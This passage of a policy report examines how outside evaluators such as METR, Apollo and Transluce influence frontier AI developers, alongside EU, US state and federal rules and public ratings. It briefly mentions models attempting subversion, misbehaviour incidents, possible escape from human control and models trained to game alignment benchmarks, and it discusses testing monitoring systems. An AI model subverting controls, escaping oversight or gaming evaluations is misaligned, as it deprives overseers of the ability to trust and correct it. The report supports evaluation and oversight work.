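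A review from May shows more clearly what METR can influence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that models of that time posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and coarse, badly framed questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

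METR also had a more basic objection, which was that Anthropic's argument covered full automation of research but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

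METR published a review and then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update covered. This is fairly strong evidence that outside criticism changed what Anthropic wrote. It is no evidence that the criticism changed a decision about a model, because METR agreed with the conclusion.

By autumn METR no longer accepted Anthropic's account of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In its review of the August risk report, METR said Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and it questioned whether the mid-July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of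 the increase.

METR published both documents on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The order of events does not establish that METR led the company to change its position.

The five days mean very little, because Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and its staff must have read the findings before publication. Any influence could have begun weeks earlier. Anthropic may also have been moving towards the same conclusion on its own, and METR's evaluators could have picked up part of their view from the company while studying its data and interviewing its staff. Lawyers preparing a securities filing also have reasons to describe a risk fully even without an outside assessment.

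Anthropic's stated reason also differs from METR's. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It therefore did not concede METR's point about the July models. METR may still have influenced the decision, but the public documents are equally consistent with Anthropic having reached it independently.

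Later changes are just as hard to attribute. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027 and created a 14-day interval before anyone can use newly trained frontier models for research. Outside evaluators hope for decisions like these about models, but Anthropic was responding to many things that autumn. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Those incidents may have done more to prompt the changes than any evaluator's report.

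The autumn findings also provide little evidence of what working inside the company adds, because METR's assessment took eleven weeks and most of the work probably came before Anthropic announced the new access on 15 October. A fair test would compare METR's 2027 reports with its earlier ones and look for problems it could not have found from the documents and interviews it already had.

Outside projects could make their influence much easier to judge by asking the developer to write down its current conclusion and plans, with a date, before they share a draft. After the review, the developer would record what it changed and why. Two paragraphs would be enough, and the developer could keep them private until the report comes out. If Anthropic had written such a note in early October, readers would know whether it already expected to declare the threshold met.

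### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and considers how to ensure that results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Working in a developer's office gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence, but what the public learns depends on what the evaluator examines, how they chose that material, and how much of it the report includes.

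For example, one confirmed attempt would disprove Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but supporting the claim is much harder. If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts, the rule used earlier for tests without failures puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 in 10,000. If the company's agents produced 10 million transcripts over the same period, there could have been as many as 3,000 attempts. That limit does not hold if the company's staff picked the transcripts, because they might have unintentionally avoided the worst cases.

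An evaluator could therefore have very good access and still have weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A small project should ask to draw its own random sample from a complete list of records, even if it sees fewer of them, because a thousand transcripts selected this way are better evidence than a much larger collection that the developer prepared.

Cotra has a deeper doubt about the whole approach of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies do not usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that the field can develop standards without relying on judgements that nobody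 else can inspect.

Apollo Research's principles partly address the first complaint. Apollo proposes that developers state safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them, an approach adapted from auditing in other high-stakes industries. OpenAI has now adopted this approach for at least one assessment. Apollo describes the principles as a minimal starting point, and they cannot supply the missing methods.

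The autumn agreements deal mostly with access and resources, and much less with the influence on decisions that Apollo also considers necessary. Transluce's full findings will reach a board committee, but the terms Transluce published do not oblige OpenAI to respond. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors shows the difficulty, because a developer can end its oversight by cancelling a contract and a bank cannot.

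A project with little bargaining power will not get a say over releases, but it can ask the developer to reply in writing to each main finding within a month, saying what it will change or why it will change nothing. OpenAI did this for the recommendations on gpt-oss. A developer that agreed to this would give a team of two or three people a public answer to its findings. METR, with six people inside Anthropic, has not visibly obtained a public answer to its claim about the July models.

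## Laws, public commitments and outside pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, and either company could end the arrangement. An outside project is in a stronger position if ignoring its work would cost the developer something, such as a fine, a broken promise, a lower rating or a lost customer. In early December 2026 the main laws, commitments and proposals were these:

| Measure | Status | Who it covers | What it requires on outside evaluation |
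|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Evaluation, but not necessarily by outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Companies that sign it | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| EU rules on the Commission's access | Law since 10 August 2026 | Providers the Commission decides to evaluate | Access for the Commission and its experts |
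| California's SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Disclosure of how they use outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Similar disclosure |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Outside assessment of internal controls |
| Three bills in Congress | Proposals | Frontier developers | Government evaluations and power to block models |

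None of the laws or commitments names a particular test or evaluator, and the bills would presumably leave that choice to a regulator. A project therefore has to persuade a developer that its work is a good way to meet a general requirement.

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and reduce *systemic risks*, harms large enough to affect the whole European market. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

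Developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list and has to show compliance another way.

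The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires independent outside evaluations of systemic risks. Developers must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A developer that has hired outsiders to test for cyberattacks still needs outsiders to test for manipulation, and fewer groups have established tests for that. Child safety and mental health are not among the four, but the Code directs developers to draw on a longer list that includes public mental health and child sexual abuse material.

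A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. A project can make this exception harder to use by writing to each signatory now to describe its qualifications and the risk it tests for, because a developer with that letter on file cannot easily tell the Commission that it could not find one.

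The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks for the risk. A saturated benchmark could hide a large increase in ability, so a quick test that is still hard would be useful to a developer at every release.

The qualifications for outside evaluators are fairly open to small groups. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. For evaluation teams in general, the Code accepts a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a published test that is either peer-reviewed or widely used. A good benchmark can therefore help its author qualify as an evaluator. An outside evaluator may be a single person, but must be financially,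 operationally and managerially independent of the developer.

The rules on access are weaker than they look, because much depends on the word "appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" partly in terms of best practice, which it defines as what the providers of these models accept as best. If no provider lets outsiders read activations, a developer can argue that best practice does not require it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes matching its three access levels to the three standards in the definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This would give evaluators something definite to ask for, but it is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind developers.

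For a small project, the most useful part of the Code may be the one on models already on sale. Each signatory has to choose an adequate number of independent evaluators and accept these terms:

- The evaluators get free access to the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available.
- The developer does not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission.
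- The developer does not retaliate against testing or publication, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing customers' data.
- The developer cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would materially increase the risk.

These terms are much better for a tester than OpenAI's published supplier wording. OpenAI signed the Code, so a project could ask to do its post-release work on the Code's terms. The developer still decides whom to accept, but it must publish its selection criteria, and a project that cannot find them should ask.

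The Code also requires something close to the written reply that embedded evaluators have had trouble getting. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains whether and how outside evaluators' input affected the decision to proceed. The report must also include any available reports by those evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public may see only a summary. An evaluator can ask in its contract for a copy of the passage about its own work.

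Outside groups can also use the Code by drafting some of the developer's paperwork. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework based on the Code, with a part on independent outside assessors, and put it in the public domain. A specialist group could similarly write two paragraphs on how to test for the risk it studies, which a company could copy into its own framework.

There is little evidence that the Code has changed developers' testing. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that in July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI described how its work matched the Code. The law evidently affected what OpenAI wrote, but OpenAI may have been doing the same tests anyway. Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first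 requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Evaluations by the Commission

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It adopted the detailed rules on 20 July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date they took effect.

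The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's employees can use, which is far more than OpenAI's embedded evaluators get. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging of the evaluation, which would protect held-out questions. The developer does not choose the experts, but it may object to one who lacks the required independence or qualifications.

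The Commission finds experts through open calls and may keep a standing list. It can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) put the panel's planned size at 60. A small group could apply to join the list, or offer its test to a panel member who works on the same risk.

The Commission considers an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months when it judges the expert's independence. A contract does not automatically exclude anyone, but a project that hopes for an appointment has reason to hesitate before accepting even a small fee from a developer. Appointed experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so they get very good access but may have nothing to publish.

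Outside groups had a chance to influence these rules. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) complained that the March draft did not require experts to declare their interests, and proposed that the Commission dismiss experts who lose their independence. The adopted version requires a declaration and allows dismissal. Uuk also asked for published summaries of findings and longer evaluations of riskier models, but the adopted chapter on evaluations provides for neither. Others may have made the same suggestions, so Uuk's influence is uncertain.

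The European Commission's AI Office has since consulted experts on who should count as a qualified evaluator. It published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and sought advice on embedded evaluations in its *Call for participants*. Applying to such a workshop takes an afternoon, and attending is a chance to argue that the Commission should recognise groups with expertise in a single risk.

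### State laws in California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by reporting that. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

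The duty to follow the framework matters more to outside projects. Before 2026, a developer that named a test in its framework could quietly stop using it. Stopping quietly could now break California law. But the duty also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep tests out of the framework, or to write that the company "may" use them.

SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. If California's attorney general regarded xAI's removal of its benchmarks and limits in June 2026 as a material change, xAI would have had to publish one. If a company drops a project's test from its framework, the project can cite this clause when it asks why.

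New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January, after amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Both laws could be vulnerable to federal action. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to override state AI laws. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July.

The laws have led developers to write documents, such as the compliance framework for SB 53 that Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Examples of developers running outside tests because of either law are much harder to find.

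### The White House Accord and proposals in Congress

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

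1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

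The third layer is about whether a company's controls work, so a test of the company's monitoring would suit it better than a benchmark of what models know. A small group could hide 200 records of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and count how many the company's system flags. If the system flagged 180, the detection rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The board committee could compare this rate from year to year.

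The clearest sign that the Accord affected anyone's conduct is OpenAI's claim that its embedded assessments fulfil it. But Altman made his pledge 17 days before the signing, so OpenAI was already moving in this direction. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Evaluators could use those meetings to propose AEF-1, ideally together through the AI Evaluator Forum.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give officials access to frontier models for testing 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an August meeting with companies produced a new voluntary framework, but the government kept its contents private. Outside projects cannot read this framework, so to design a test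 that fits it, they would have to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation what the center needs.

Congress has passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
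- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. All three would probably help outside projects most if the regulator bought or borrowed tests instead of writing all of its own.

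OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power an evaluator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared proposals that the two companies published eight days apart. OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic's proposal, modelled on aircraft regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This difference matters more to a small project than the number of tests a law requires, because a developer takes a test far more seriously if failing it can stop a launch.

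### Ratings and public comparisons

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. No company got more than a C+ in the December 2025 index. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies' outside testing with the Code of Practice, and its *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does the same for how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. The comparisons include companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, so they apply some pressure where the Code cannot.

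The institute's survey of companies also gives outsiders information for judging adoption, such as OpenAI's list of who tested o3 early. The list does not show that OpenAI gave anyone access in order to get a better grade.

Stelling and colleagues' ratings of safety frameworks give companies more specific things to improve. The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion could have reached 52%. A project could look for a criterion on which a developer trails its competitors and offer work to close the gap. But the company might improve the document and leave its testing unchanged.

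A promise with a deadline seems to work better than a grade, though not very reliably. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the commitments also covered outside evaluations. xAI produced a draft in February 2025, when the framework was due. It said it would release a new version within three months but took about six, even though a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly pointed out the missed date.

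### Customers and campaigns

A large customer can require tests as a condition of buying. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies. The memo was mainly about political neutrality and did not require an outside safety test. But a customer could use a short contract clause to ask who outside the company had tested the model, which version they had, and where they published the results.

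Smaller buyers may be easier to persuade. A school district choosing a chatbot could ask each supplier for its KORA score, and a supplier without one could run the benchmark for free. Pebble's change of model provider suggests this can work, although there is no sign that any frontier developer changed a model in response.

Public campaigns have also tried to hold companies to their promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it had honoured its commitments. It is difficult to connect the campaign to a particular change in Google's testing.

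A campaign could ask for something narrower, namely a public commitment to run tests that a trusted certifier has approved. This would be easier to check than a promise to "work with third parties", and it would not require campaigners to agree on how dangerous AI is. No frontier developer appears to have made such a promise. A useful version would include:

- a trigger, such as every new model that exceeds the last one on agreed benchmarks
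- a certifier that does not write the tests or take money from the companies
- a date by which the company publishes the results
- what the company will do if the model fails

Finding a certifier may be the hardest part. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading companies. A project that campaigns for its own test would also look self-interested, so it should support a certifier that could reject that test. If the approved tests rarely change, companies can train for them, so the certifier needs the power to replace tests without asking the companies.

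### Whether formal rules favour large auditors

Formal requirements tend to suit large firms, which already have lawyers, security staff and insurance. If a security certificate cost $30,000 a year, it would take 6% of a small group's $500,000 budget but a negligible share of the budget of a consulting firm such as Accenture. Large contractors are already in this market. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi.

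Rules can also encourage companies to do the minimum. A developer required to get one outside evaluation of a risk has little legal reason to pay for a second, and it may prefer the evaluator least likely to cause trouble. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary transparency rests "only on their goodwill", which he did not think was enough. He is right, but a badly written requirement could lead developers to replace a few serious assessments with many superficial ones.

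Supporters of accreditation reply that it can open the market to new evaluators. Developers now tend to choose evaluators they already know, and a recognised qualification would at least give an unknown group a way to prove its competence. Uuk proposed that the Commission fund independent evaluators, train new ones and keep a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office. He also suggested that past jobs at AI companies not count against evaluators until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. This would enlarge the field quickly, but many of the first official evaluators could be judging their former colleagues.

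Whether accreditation helps small groups depends mostly on its design. It could help them a great deal if the scheme accredits evaluators for a single risk, sets fees by group size and lets several groups share a secure testing site. But requiring every evaluator to be able to audit a whole company would exclude nearly all of them. Shared standards such as AEF-1 are a safer option in the meantime, because they are free to use and a developer can accept them without waiting for a government.

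A small project can also work for the large auditors. A consulting firm that wins a contract to check a developer's biological safeguards will probably need virologists and unpublished questions, and the firm may be easier to reach than the developer. The project should insist that the final report separately list its name, its findings and any limits on its access. Otherwise the auditor can give a favourable overall opinion that the project's results do not support.
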